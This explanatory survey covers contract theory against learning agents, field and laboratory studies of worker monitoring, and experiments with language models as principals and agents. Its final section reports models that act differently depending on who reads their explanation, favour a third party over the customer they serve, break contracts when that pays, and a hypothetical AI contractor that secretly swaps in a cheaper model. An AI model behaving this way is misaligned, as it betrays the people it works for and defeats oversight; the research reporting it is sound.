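|---|---|---|---|
| Record after 500 paid rounds | 0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Change in each unpaid round | 0 | −0.17 | −0.5 |
| Record after 1,000 rounds | 0 | 0 | −166.7 |

The agent works hard for the first 500 rounds. When the pay stops, the record of hard work falls fastest, so he soon switches to moderate work. The record of moderate work takes another 500 rounds to fall to zero, and he works without pay until it does. The principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, or 417 in total, compared with 333 under the best fixed contract. The agent gains 83 in the first half and loses it in the second.

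In what Guruganesh and colleagues call a free-fall contract, the principal pays the agent a fixed share of output for a time and then stops paying. They prove that if she can pay only a share, the best free-fall contract earns her at least as much against a mean-based agent as any other sequence of shares. Lowering the share gradually is worse because she pays him while he is working less hard. If she makes those payments earlier, he works harder while he receives them, and she keeps part of the extra output. To find the best starting share and the time to stop paying, she only has to compare pairs of shares at which he is indifferent between two neighbouring levels of effort.

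If the principal can set a separate payment for each of several outcomes, a free-fall contract may no longer be best. In one case with four actions, the best free-fall contract earns her at most 0.753 per round, while a more complicated sequence earns at least 0.764.

The principal's gain depends on the agent having a middle option. If he can only idle or work hard, the best fixed share is 1/2. If she pays him 2/3 for 500 rounds, she overpays by 83 in total. His record then keeps him working hard without pay for 167 rounds, which saves her 83, so she only breaks even. With three options, 2/3 is already one of the best fixed shares, so she loses nothing by offering it. Offering it also builds up a record for moderate work, which he wasn't doing, and she later uses that record to get unpaid work.

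### How both sides can gain

Under a free-fall contract, the agent earns the same total payoff as if the principal had offered the average share throughout. He therefore gains from the manipulation if this average is higher than the fixed share she would otherwise have chosen.

Suppose the agent produces 4 per round by idling, 9 by working moderately at a cost of 3, and 19 by working hard at a cost of 11. He needs a share of 0.6 to work moderately and 0.8 to work hard. The principal's best fixed contract pays him nothing, because she would have to give up too much of the output to get any effort. With a free-fall contract, she pays 0.8 for three quarters of the time and nothing for the rest:

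| Contract | Principal, per round | Agent, per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing throughout | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Share of 0.6 throughout | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Share of 0.8 throughout | 3.8 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Share of 0.8, then nothing | 5.1 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

The principal finds it worthwhile to pay for hard work now because she expects free work later. The agent works unpaid in the last quarter but is still better off than under the contract the principal would otherwise have offered.

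Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases survive small changes in the numbers, so they are not rare coincidences. Compared with the best fixed contract, the total gain with n actions can grow in proportion to n, and the agent's payoff in proportion to the logarithm of n. Mean-based buyers in auctions do worse. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller who knows how such a buyer learns can take the whole surplus.

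### When the principal does not know the end date

The timing of the drop depends on how long the relationship will last. In the first example, if the relationship ends unexpectedly after 500 rounds, the principal has earned only what the best fixed contract would have given her. If it runs past 1,000 rounds and she still pays nothing, the agent starts to idle, and by round 1,250 she has lost her advantage.

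The principal can keep her lead over the best fixed contract by offering slightly more than 1/3 from round 1,000 on. The agent then keeps working moderately, and she earns about 1/3 per round, as she would under the fixed contract. Her lead therefore stays at 83 in total, which is 25% of the fixed contract's earnings after 1,000 rounds, 12.5% after 2,000 and 5% after 5,000. To increase it, she would have to raise the average share again, and she would fall behind while doing so.

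Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the principal knows only that the relationship will last between T and γT rounds, where γ now measures her uncertainty. For any percentage lead over the best fixed contract, there is a γ beyond which she cannot guarantee that lead at every possible end date, even by randomizing her offers. The lead she can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/log γ, but it stays positive if she could have gained by knowing the end date. The agent doesn't need to know the end date, because some no-regret algorithms work without it.

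### What the principal can secure, and what limits her

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) began the general theory of playing against a learner by extending Braverman and colleagues' work on auctions to any two-player game with finitely many actions. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy to which the other player responds as well as possible. For a principal, this is her income from the best fixed contract with an agent who understands it.

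Deng and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, the knowing player can get as close as she likes to this value against any no-regret learner. She cannot beat it by a fixed amount per round if the learner has only two actions, if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has no swap regret. If the learner is mean-based and has three or more actions, she can sometimes beat it.

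Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, worked out how close to the benchmark she must be. Let U* be the benchmark per round, Reg(T) the agent's regret after T rounds, and SReg(T) his swap regret. Up to constant factors, their three results are:

- Against a no-regret agent, the principal can secure at least U* − √(Reg(T)/T).
- Against a no-swap-regret agent, she can earn at most U* + SReg(T)/T.
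- Against a mean-based agent, she can sometimes earn significantly more than U*.

The first bound contains a square root because the agent's mistakes can cost the principal much more than they cost him. She can make them rarer by paying him more than necessary, so that each mistake costs him at least some margin m. If his average regret is δ, he then makes mistakes in at most a fraction δ/m of rounds. She loses about m to the extra pay and about δ/m to the mistakes, and the total is smallest when m is √δ. With an average regret of 0.0001, she would add a margin of about 0.01 and accept mistakes in up to 1% of rounds.

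These are worst-case guarantees, and the first can be weak. In the three-effort project, with payments capped at 1 and an average regret and swap regret of 0.0001, Lin and Chen's formulas put what she can earn per round between 0.195 and 0.335, compared with a U* of 0.333. The standard bound for multiplicative weights, given in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), guarantees regret this low only after hundreds of millions of rounds.

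Lin and Chen proved their third result with an example about persuasion instead of pay. A sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals to a receiver, who learns how to respond to each. In the first half of the rounds, each signal stands for one state. The sender then swaps the signals' meanings. The receiver keeps relying on records from the first half, and the sender earns about 1/2 per round, although her benchmark is zero.

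The second result holds even if the principal knows something about the environment that the agent doesn't. But an agent with private information can lose this protection. In auctions, for instance, a seller can sometimes exploit a no-swap-regret buyer who privately knows what the goods are worth to him. Protecting such a buyer requires a stricter standard of learning.

### Algorithms that protect the agent

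A mean-based agent under the first free-fall contract ends with no regret in the ordinary sense, because no single level of effort would have earned him more than the zero he earned overall. But his swap regret is large, because he would have gained 83 by idling in every round he worked moderately.

A no-swap-regret agent in effect keeps a separate record for the rounds in which he chose moderate work. Hartline describes such a learner as gathering fresh data when he switches actions. All the rounds of moderate work come after the pay has stopped, so the agent soon sees that idling would have been better. The principal would get almost no unpaid work from him and would do better with the best fixed contract.

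Hartline warns that this protection can take effect slowly. If the agent loses only a tiny amount by choosing the action the principal prefers, he may choose it often without much regret, and she can benefit for a long time.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that, in ordinary two-player games, any no-regret algorithm that leaves the other player nothing to gain from changing strategy over time must also be no-swap-regret. No other algorithm does better than a no-swap-regret one against every possible opponent. Some standard algorithms fail this test. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) notes that in some games, for example, multiplicative weights is never the best choice, whatever the learner believes about the other player's payoffs.

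A no-swap-regret agent is well protected but can still earn less than a mean-based one. In the example where idling produces 4, the principal offers a no-swap-regret agent nothing and he earns nothing, whereas a mean-based agent earns 2.4 per round. This is compatible with the 2025 result, which rules out an algorithm that does better against every opponent but allows one that does better against a particular principal. An agent who doesn't know what his work is worth to the principal can't tell in advance which algorithm will earn him more.

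The protection also fails for groups. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider the owner of an online marketplace who faces several sellers with learning algorithms. Even if every seller's algorithm is no-swap-regret, the owner may gain by changing her behaviour over time. They designed algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without shared random numbers, as long as every seller follows the scheme. But these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is impractical in large games. They prove that no efficient method can give the same protection in general if such equilibria are as hard to find as computer scientists believe.

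The difficulty of exploiting a mean-based agent may partly protect him. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best plan against a known mean-based learner. Their proof uses specially constructed games with many actions. The result offers little protection to an agent who is paid a share, because the best free-fall contract is easy to compute.

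Noise in the learner's feedback is not a reliable defence either. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games, such as a penalty kicker facing a goalkeeper who learns from unreliable reports. Under some conditions, the kicker's total gain can still grow with the square root of the number of kicks, as it could without noise. But her gain per kick shrinks toward zero in any such game, so this finding does not show how well noise would protect an agent under contract.

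### What the principal has to know and promise

To use a free-fall contract, the principal needs to know the agent's costs, how his effort affects the outcome, roughly when the relationship will end, and that he is mean-based. She doesn't need to know his exact algorithm or see what he does. Guruganesh and colleagues say that she can easily learn the costs and probabilities by sampling, but this may be optimistic if the agent resists. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) points out that a learner can accept a limited amount of regret in order to frustrate the other player's attempts to explore.

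Lin and Chen's principal needs much less information about how the agent learns if she only wants to secure nearly U*. She can offer one contract throughout, and to choose it, all she needs to know about his learning is a bound on his regret.

Under the free-fall contract, the principal must pay what she has offered in each round, but she promises nothing about later rounds. In Lin and Chen's model, she doesn't commit even within a round. The agent chooses how he will respond before he knows her decision, and she may know his algorithm and adapt to it. Their ceiling for a no-swap-regret agent still holds.

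A binding promise never to change the share would rule out the free-fall contract. In the three-effort project, the promise would lower the principal's payoff by 83 and could make the agent better off, depending on which of the two best shares she chose. In the example where idling produces 4, it would make both worse off, since she would offer him nothing.

The agent's long memory is a more doubtful assumption. He keeps working without pay for 500 rounds because he gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. If he averaged only the last ten rounds, he would idle after about five unpaid ones, so a shorter memory would protect him here. An agent who looked ahead could also foresee that the principal would stop paying, and would not rely on past rounds.

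### Whether the uninformed side can catch up

In all of these results, one side plans ahead and the other follows a learning rule. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when both sides choose their algorithms strategically. The players repeat a single randomly drawn game indefinitely. One player knows which game it is, while the other has only a signal that reveals the game with some probability and is otherwise uninformative. In equilibrium, neither player can raise their long-run average payoff by switching algorithms.

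They proved that there is always an equilibrium in which the informed player earns her Stackelberg value. In this equilibrium, she plays her best fixed strategy in every round, and the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. But however accurate the uninformed player's signal is, as long as it is imperfect, there are games in which no equilibrium gives him his Stackelberg value on average, even after unlimited repetition.

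This is because the informed player can act as though they were playing a different game. For example, an agent can refuse low offers to make his costs look higher. In the earlier task, which is worth 4 to the principal and costs the agent either 1 or 3, the principal would earn 2 on average if she knew the cost. She cannot learn enough from his refusals to earn that much.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the uninformed player may still learn which game he is playing. He may be unable to profit from this knowledge, however, because the informed player would have behaved differently if she had expected him to use it. He can reach his Stackelberg value if he gets increasingly accurate information from an outside source that she cannot influence. In the task example, an independent study of the agent's costs could therefore be worth paying for, even if the principal expects a very long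 relationship.

They attribute the more optimistic results in earlier work to the assumption that at least one player is not fully strategic. Many of the methods for a learning principal make this assumption by relying on a myopic agent.

The better-informed player is guaranteed this advantage only if she knows the game perfectly. In one of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' examples, her payoffs are the same in both possible games, so she learns nothing from them. The other player can choose an action that gives him a payoff between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other. After one round, he knows which game they are playing, even if her initial signal was more accurate than his.

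## Experiments with people and firms

In theory, an agent with limited liability loses rent when the principal gets a better measure of his effort. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) examined this in practice in *Monitoring in Small Firms* by letting some minibus owners in Kenya see how their drivers drove. An earlier version of the study, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), describes the contracts more fully and estimates what each side gained or lost.

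### Kenyan minibus owners and their drivers

The owners hire drivers by the day. Each morning the owner sets a revenue target, and the driver keeps whatever he earns beyond it. If he misses the target, she expects the whole day's revenue and might not hire him again. This is close to renting him the bus for a fixed fee, but it doesn't solve the hidden-action problem because the driver is too poor to make up the fee after a bad day and the owner pays for repairs. He can take a shortcut over bumpy, unlicensed roads to get past a traffic jam, and she pays for the damaged shock absorbers and any fine.

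Kelley and colleagues fitted trackers to 255 minibuses whose owners each managed only one. For six months, a random half of the owners could use a phone app to see where the bus went, how long and how far it drove, and how often the driver broke safety rules. Drivers in both groups knew about the trackers, and each owner with the app decided whether to tell her driver that she could see the data. The app didn't show how many passengers rode, so she still couldn't see his revenue.

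UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) gives these results from the published version:

| | Effect of giving the owner the data |
|---|---|
| Daily target | about 5% lower |
| Driver's hours | about 10% longer |
| Repair costs | about 45% lower |
| Owner's profit | almost 14% higher by the fourth month |
| Driver's earnings | unchanged |

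By the sixth month, drivers whose owners had the data were working almost an hour and a half more than the usual 14 hours each day. Since their earnings did not change, they made about 9% less per hour.

Part of the owners' gain was a real saving, because more careful driving did less damage. But repair costs fell by only about $2 a day, which seems too little to explain a rise in profit that reached $4.40 a day in the fourth and fifth months. Kelley and colleagues suggest that drivers may also have handed over more money when they missed the target, because they thought the owner could now better estimate their earnings.

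The 2021 version estimates what the relationship is worth to the owner and the driver over time. Without monitoring, the job was worth $442 more to the driver than his best alternative, and the relationship was worth $1,116 to the owner. Monitoring raised the owner's value by $41 and lowered the driver's by $31, so about three quarters of her gain came at his expense.

The driver's loss is uncertain because it depends on how much he dislikes working longer hours but driving more safely. The estimate assumes that his work became 22% more burdensome. If the increase were less than 10%, he would gain from monitoring, and if it were more than 25%, he and the owner together would lose. When Kelley and colleagues fitted their model to the changes in profits and drivers' income as well as the change in the target, they found that both gained.

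Most drivers seemed to like the trackers. Of the 60% who answered a text-message survey six months after the study, 96% preferred driving with one, and a quarter said it had improved their relationship with the owner. They may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But careful drivers also have something to gain from a record of their work. Schönholzer told UC Santa Cruz that good drivers often struggled to convince sceptical owners that they had done their job.

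The owners' demand for the information was surprisingly low. At the end of the study, they were willing to pay only about $45 on average for the device, which cost $125, even though Kelley and colleagues calculated that the extra profit would cover that cost within three months. The $45 is close to the model's estimate of $41, but far below the $1,200 a year in extra profit that the trial's figures imply. Either those figures overstate the benefit, or many owners lacked the cash or the confidence to make a good investment.

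Six months may also be too short to show who keeps the gain. Owners who see their drivers' hours and routes can gradually work out what the buses could earn. They lowered the target during the trial, but they might raise it once they knew more. Drivers who expected this would have reason to hold back, as in the ratchet effect.

A pilot study in Addis Ababa used the same kind of contract but did not show owners the data. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety*, tracked 50 minibuses. They posted some drivers' weekly counts of speeding and sudden braking in a group chat with other drivers. Other drivers started each week with a bonus of 1,000 birr and lost 100 for each violation. Drivers in the group chat committed perhaps one or two fewer violations a week, while the bonus had no clear effect. Only about two thirds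 of the 50 drivers were randomly assigned to their groups, so these estimates are very uncertain. If a larger trial confirmed them, it would suggest that drivers can become safer without the owner learning anything.

### On-board computers in American trucks

A trucking company can also motivate a driver to take care of his truck by having him own it, since he then bears the cost of rough driving. But ownership may give him and the company more to haggle over. Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, argued that companies would rely less on driver ownership once on-board computers let them measure driving directly. They found that driver ownership fell where companies adopted the computers, especially for long hauls, and that company drivers with computers drove better than those without.

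On-board computers also helped companies decide where to send their trucks. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard used data from 1987 to 1997 to separate this use from improving drivers' incentives. Features that improved incentives led shippers to carry more goods in their own trucks, while features that improved the allocation of trucks led them to hire outside carriers more often. The first kind of feature provides decision-influencing information, and the second provides decision-facilitating information.

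Companies chose whether to install the computers, and those with the most to gain were more likely to install them, for example where the driver's effort mattered most. These studies are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. Changes in ownership also don't show how the parties divided the gain, because a driver who stops owning his truck gives up the profits of ownership but also avoids its costs and risks.

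The American government later required millions of truck drivers to record their working hours electronically. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* compares inspections and crashes before and after this change, and finds that drivers broke the rules on working hours less often. It also considers whether drivers compensated by breaking rules that the devices did not monitor. A driver who can no longer hide an extra hour at the wheel might speed instead.

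### When monitoring backfires

Monitoring one part of a job can make people less conscientious about the rest. Belot and Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of their work. The checks improved accuracy only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but they made the students much less punctual whatever the penalties. About 10% of the students stole coins, and the checks had no effect on theft.

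In Liberia, tracking helped with some truck drivers and alienated others. In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, De Rochambeau (2017) offered managers free GPS trackers for trucks chosen at random from a sample of 150. Dirt roads and heavy rain make journey times hard to predict, so drivers can take long breaks without arousing suspicion. Drivers with trackers went 58% faster on average, partly because they took shorter breaks, and did not have more accidents than the others. These figures come from interviews with drivers and managers, because the comparison trucks had no trackers to record their speed.

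The managers nevertheless turned down the free tracker for 35% of the trucks. They tended to install it for drivers who had been slower and broken more rules. Tracking did little to increase the speed of drivers who had already worked hard, and these drivers became less careful with their trucks and less likely to follow the manager's rules. They also reported lower job satisfaction and worse relations with the manager. De Rochambeau's explanation is that these drivers want to show that they work hard without supervision, which they cannot do once a tracker gives them another reason to work.

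Few of the Liberian drivers had a financial stake in going faster. Only 21% received any performance pay, and it made up less than 5% of their wages, so most of the gain probably went to the firms.

A German bakery chain increased its sales by checking on its staff less. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024) describe how they persuaded the firm to drop two checklists in a random half of its 145 stores. Workers had to sign one every day to confirm that they had carried out instructions such as smiling at customers, and they used the other to record the cash in the registers, sold-out items and messages for the next shift. Over ten months, sales rose by 2.7% in the stores without these checklists, and fewer store managers left. Waste and theft did not increase, but more unskilled workers left, possibly because they had benefited from the structure the checklists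 provided.

The extra time does not seem to explain the rise in sales, which was similar in busy and quiet hours. Friebel and colleagues found greater trust and commitment among workers in the stores without the checklists. But head office had rarely looked at the completed forms, so it gave up little information by dropping them. The trial is therefore better evidence of the harm from checks that workers resent than of whether the firm would benefit from knowing less. The firm had also told these workers that it trusted them, which may itself have had an effect. It later dropped the first checklist everywhere but restored the second, which some workers had found useful.

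In both trials, people in the firm could tell where monitoring would help. The Liberian managers mostly tracked the drivers who responded well to being tracked. The bakery's regional managers predicted before the trial which stores would do better without the checklists. Sales rose by 5% in those stores and not at all in the others. A principal who knows her agents well may therefore do better by monitoring only some of them.

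### Hidden effort in the laboratory

The information in these studies concerned what workers did, except for the features that helped American companies allocate their trucks. None of the field trials varied what the principal or agent knew about the environment, such as passenger demand or road conditions. *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) came closer by varying who learned the outcome, which depends on both effort and luck.

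In an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, 754 students in Cologne bargained in pairs over a contract for a project worth either 26 or 14 to the principal. The project was worth 26 with probability 5/6 if the agent worked, which cost him 4, and always 14 if he didn't. Without a contract, each got 5. Hoppe and Schmitz varied whether the contract could specify effort, whether both parties or only the principal learned the outcome, and whether the two could exchange messages. Each pair played only once.

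When both parties see the outcome, the principal can pay for success. A bonus of at least 4.8 makes work worthwhile for a risk-neutral agent, since 5/6 of 4.8 is 4. When only the principal sees it, the contract has to pay the same wage whatever the outcome, so a selfish agent has no reason to work if effort is hidden too.

| Who sees the outcome | Effort | Messages | Pairs where the agent worked | Principal earned | Agent earned |
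|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | hidden | no | 61% | 9.07 | 8.32 |
| Both | in the contract | no | 81% | 9.78 | 8.82 |
| Both | hidden | yes | 81% | 9.49 | 9.36 |
| Both | in the contract | yes | 87% | 9.83 | 9.32 |
| Principal only | hidden | no | 6% | 6.51 | 7.28 |
| Principal only | in the contract | no | 70% | 10.74 | 7.21 |
| Principal only | hidden | yes | 40% | 8.15 | 8.15 |
| Principal only | in the contract | yes | 65% | 9.94 | 7.60 |

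The students responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. When effort was hidden and both parties saw the outcome but could not exchange messages, 32 of the 43 contracts included a bonus large enough, in theory, to make the agent work. Agents worked under 27 of those 32 contracts, but under only one of the other 11.

The value of observing effort depended on what else the contract could use. Without messages, when only the principal saw the outcome, she earned 4.23 more on average if the contract could include effort. When the agent saw the outcome too, she earned only 0.71 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Being able to include effort in the contract lowered the agent's earnings by 0.07 when only the principal saw the outcome and raised them by 0.50 when both did.

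When effort was hidden, the principal was worse off if only she saw the outcome. Without messages, she earned 2.56 less than when the agent saw it too, because she couldn't use what she knew to motivate him. When the contract could specify effort, she earned 0.96 more if only she saw the outcome, and the agent earned 1.61 less. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute this to the risk the principal bears when she pays a fixed wage for an uncertain outcome, and many pairs agreed on a lower wage to compensate her.

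Messages partly made up for the missing information. They raised the proportion of agents who worked from 6% to 40% when effort was hidden and only the principal saw the outcome. Pairs who could exchange messages also agreed on higher wages. About two thirds of the conversations that came before an agent worked included a promise to work, compared with almost none of the others. Being able to put effort in the contract was worth 1.79 to the principal with messages and 4.23 without them. A principal who can talk to the agent first should therefore be willing to pay less for monitoring.

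In this experiment, the outcome is an imperfect substitute for the environment because the principal can also learn something about effort from it. The earlier experiments on forgoing information concerned the environment, but neither participant was paying the other for hidden effort. An experimenter could test the Klagenfurt simulations by showing one party a longer record of past conditions than the other and comparing what each side earns.

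### How much the principal leaves the agent

In the standard model, a principal who can charge the agent a fee leaves him no rent. People seem reluctant to go that far. Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, found that agents mostly chose the action with the highest expected profit, but that principals' offers differed from the theory's predictions. The offers followed three rules:

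- The agent gets at least as much for a good outcome as for a bad one.
- The agent never risks a loss.
- The agent's profit is no higher than the principal's.

The second rule amounts to limited liability, even if the principal is free to charge the agent. A principal who follows it may therefore have to leave the agent a rent, which better information about his effort can reduce. The third rule limits the principal's generosity, and Hoppe and Schmitz report that principals in these experiments kept at least half of the surplus.

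The contracts in Hoppe and Schmitz's own experiment are harder to attribute to fairness. When both parties saw the outcome and the contract could specify effort, most pairs that agreed on high effort chose a wage of 15 for success and 9 for failure. After the cost of effort, each party earned 11 from success and 5 from failure. But the parties bargained on nearly equal terms, so the theory also predicts equal average earnings, and two people who dislike risk might share it equally for selfish reasons.

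The same doubt applies to the Kenyan owners who lowered their targets. They may have thought it unfair to ask for safer driving without giving something in return. But Kelley and colleagues estimate that losing a driver costs an owner the equivalent of 51 days' profit, so even a selfish owner had reason to keep the driver satisfied.

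## Experiments with language models as principals and agents

Researchers have also run experiments on conflicts between principals and agents with software in place of people. Most use language models, which are programs trained on text that can read the rules of a game and reply with a decision. The experimenter controls exactly what each player knows, but the payoffs are usually just numbers in the instructions. A contract is an incentive only if it can change what the agent chooses, so *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) measures the agent's response instead of assuming it.

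### The first experiments

In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave a shopping assistant two principals, instructing it to act in the customer's best interests but also to maximise the profits of the oil company Shell. The customer preferred an electric car, and the shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. The assistant had to choose one and explain why. The customer always learned of the choice, but Phelps and Ranson varied who would read the explanation.

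| Who would read the explanation | GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche | GPT-4 chose the Porsche |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and the customer | 71% | 100% |
| Shell only | 66% | 100% |
| The customer only | 0% | 100% |
| Nobody | 5% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 favoured Shell only when Shell would read its explanation, and whether the customer would also read it made little difference. GPT-4 almost always favoured Shell. GPT-3.5 behaved like an agent who works for whoever is watching, but it received no pay and made no effort. Phelps and Ranson acknowledge that they did not separate hidden actions from other kinds of hidden information. Their results are also missing 28 of the 120 GPT-3.5 answers from trials in which Shell would not see the explanation, and 3 of the 120 from trials in which it would.

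Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) trained the principal and the agent by reinforcement learning with neural networks. Their tasks have several stages. At each stage, the principal offers a payment for each outcome, the agent takes a hidden action, and the outcome determines what comes next.

In one example, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%. The good outcome is worth 1.56 to the principal. With only one stage, the principal would pay 1 for a good outcome and earn 0.5 on average, and the agent would keep an average rent of 0.1. With more stages, the payment also has to account for the agent's expected later rents, because effort now affects which stage the agent reaches.

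On randomly generated tasks, the trained principal earned within 1–2% of the optimum against an agent who responded perfectly. She aimed for the right action in only about 90% of situations, so her mistakes were probably in situations that seldom arose or mattered little. Although the agent's action was hidden, she had access during training to his estimates of what each action was worth to him, so the result doesn't show how well a principal would do without that knowledge. Ivanov and colleagues did not vary this advantage, and their larger experiment, in which two agents collect coins, leaves out hidden actions.

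### Choosing and keeping a contract

In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025), Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu used language models as both principals and agents. The principals chose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and the agents chose how much costly effort to supply. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Malenfant reports that the models favoured enforceable incentive contracts over trust, and that they came closer to the equilibrium when they deliberated more. The agents had the usual advantage of knowing their own effort.

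A principal may have good reason not to trust such agents. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language models broke contracts when doing so benefited them. They also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule. The Cologne students worked more often when they could exchange messages, but a promise from one of these models would be a poor substitute for enforceable pay.

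Repeating an experiment with the same model may also add less evidence than recruiting more people for a human experiment would. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played a buyer and a seller who decides whether to adapt a product for the buyer. The buyer can see this choice, so effort isn't hidden. Most outcomes were identical across games played under the same conditions.

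### An agent who hides which model he uses

A firm that buys answers from an AI contractor faces a hidden-action problem, because the contractor can secretly use a cheaper language model or let it reason for less time. If the firm pays for each token (a fragment of text that the model reads or writes), the contractor also earns more by making the model write longer answers than needed. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the firm instead pays the contractor a share α of the value of accurate answers.

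In their model, accuracy after x tokens is

q = M(1 − e^(−k(x − b))).

The first b tokens produce no correct answers. After that, accuracy rises toward a ceiling M, at a speed that depends on k. If each token costs the agent c, he keeps buying tokens until one more would cost as much as his share of the accuracy it adds. This gives

x = b + ln(α/τ)/k, where τ = c/(Mk).

If the agent had only one model, the principal's best share would be √τ. With two models, she may have to offer more to make him use the stronger one.

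Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small models answering mathematics questions. For one pair, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the ceilings were 50% and 82% accuracy, and they set the costs at 0.005 and 0.02 per token. The agent should switch to the stronger model at a share of 0.367. The following table uses their fitted numbers to calculate what better observation would be worth, if each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the principal and she cannot charge a fee:

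| What the principal sees | Tokens used | Accuracy | Principal earns | Agent earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 592 | 70.5% | 44.6 | 14.0 | 58.6 |
| Accuracy and which model he uses | 490 | 63.4% | 49.0 | 4.6 | 53.6 |
| Accuracy, model and tokens | 804 | 77.8% | 61.7 | 0 | 61.7 |

If the principal can see which model the agent uses, she can insist on the stronger one and cut his share to 0.227. She gains 4.4, but he loses 9.4 and buys less reasoning, so accuracy falls. If she can also see how many tokens he uses, she can prescribe the efficient number and pay only his costs, which earns her 61.7. She could earn the same amount without seeing either by selling him the job for a fixed fee.

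In the experiment, bandit algorithms made the decisions and the language models only answered the questions. The agent's algorithm learned over 2,000 rounds, each with a random share and 16 questions. Across mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the theory predicted that the agent would switch models in ten pairs, and in all ten it learned to switch within 16% of the predicted share. In the other four pairs, it correctly learned to use the same model throughout.

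The principal's algorithm then tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled close to the predicted optimum. In the example, the trained agent switched to the stronger model at a share of 0.409 instead of the formula's 0.367. A principal who relied on the formula would have offered too little to make the agent switch and earned about 30, compared with about 42 at the agent's actual switching point.

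The agent could hide his choices and had finished learning before the principal started. Sreenivas and Larson didn't vary either advantage. The agent's behaviour was also fixed while the principal learned, so he couldn't use his head start to mislead her.

Three larger language models, with 31 to 70 billion parameters, were also tested as the agent. Each was given the results of its last 20 decisions. All three used the stronger model more often when the share was higher, but two used it too often at low shares, and all bought too few tokens. These agents all had the same history length and faced randomly drawn shares. An experiment closer to the Klagenfurt simulations would have given the principal and agent histories of different lengths.

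The principal may have to pay to find out how accurate the answers are. If checking costs a fixed amount each round, her best share doesn't change, but she should not offer the contract if the check costs more than she would otherwise earn. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* reduces this cost by having the principal start with a cheap, crude measure and pay for a detailed inspection only after some results. In tests on question-answering and programming data, this worked better than contracts that didn't adapt. This approach resembles Holmström's suggestion that a principal investigate only after bad outcomes.

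### When the hidden effort is finding something out

Malenfant studied teams instead of a principal and an agent. In the main version of the game, two language models each choose from a list of options. The options' values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe, and only the other player can find out which one. A player that investigates pays 0.10 and gives up a chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. It can then post an anonymous warning. Each player earns 0.15 for a correct final choice and another 0.50 if both players choose correctly.

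If warnings are the only way to choose correctly, each player earns 0.55 when both investigate and 0.35 when both keep to their own tasks. A player who investigates alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. A selfish player should therefore investigate only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will too.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always cooperated and varied the tested model's share of the team reward. With share α and investigation cost k, investigating changes the model's own payoff by

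α − 0.35 − k.

Three models followed this formula closely. The table shows how often they investigated when the gain was just below, at or just above zero:

| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Two others, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, investigated more than half the time regardless of their share. Fable investigated in 98% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus investigated in 46% of such cases and was more willing to accept a large loss than a small one. In some of their explanations, the models gave priority to protecting the partner from an unsafe choice.

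This generosity did not carry over to the full game. When both players were language models, Fable investigated only 27% of the time, and none of its teams succeeded. Sol's teams always succeeded, and Opus's did so 78% of the time. Among 14 models with publicly available weights, the best team success rate was 27%, and eight never succeeded.

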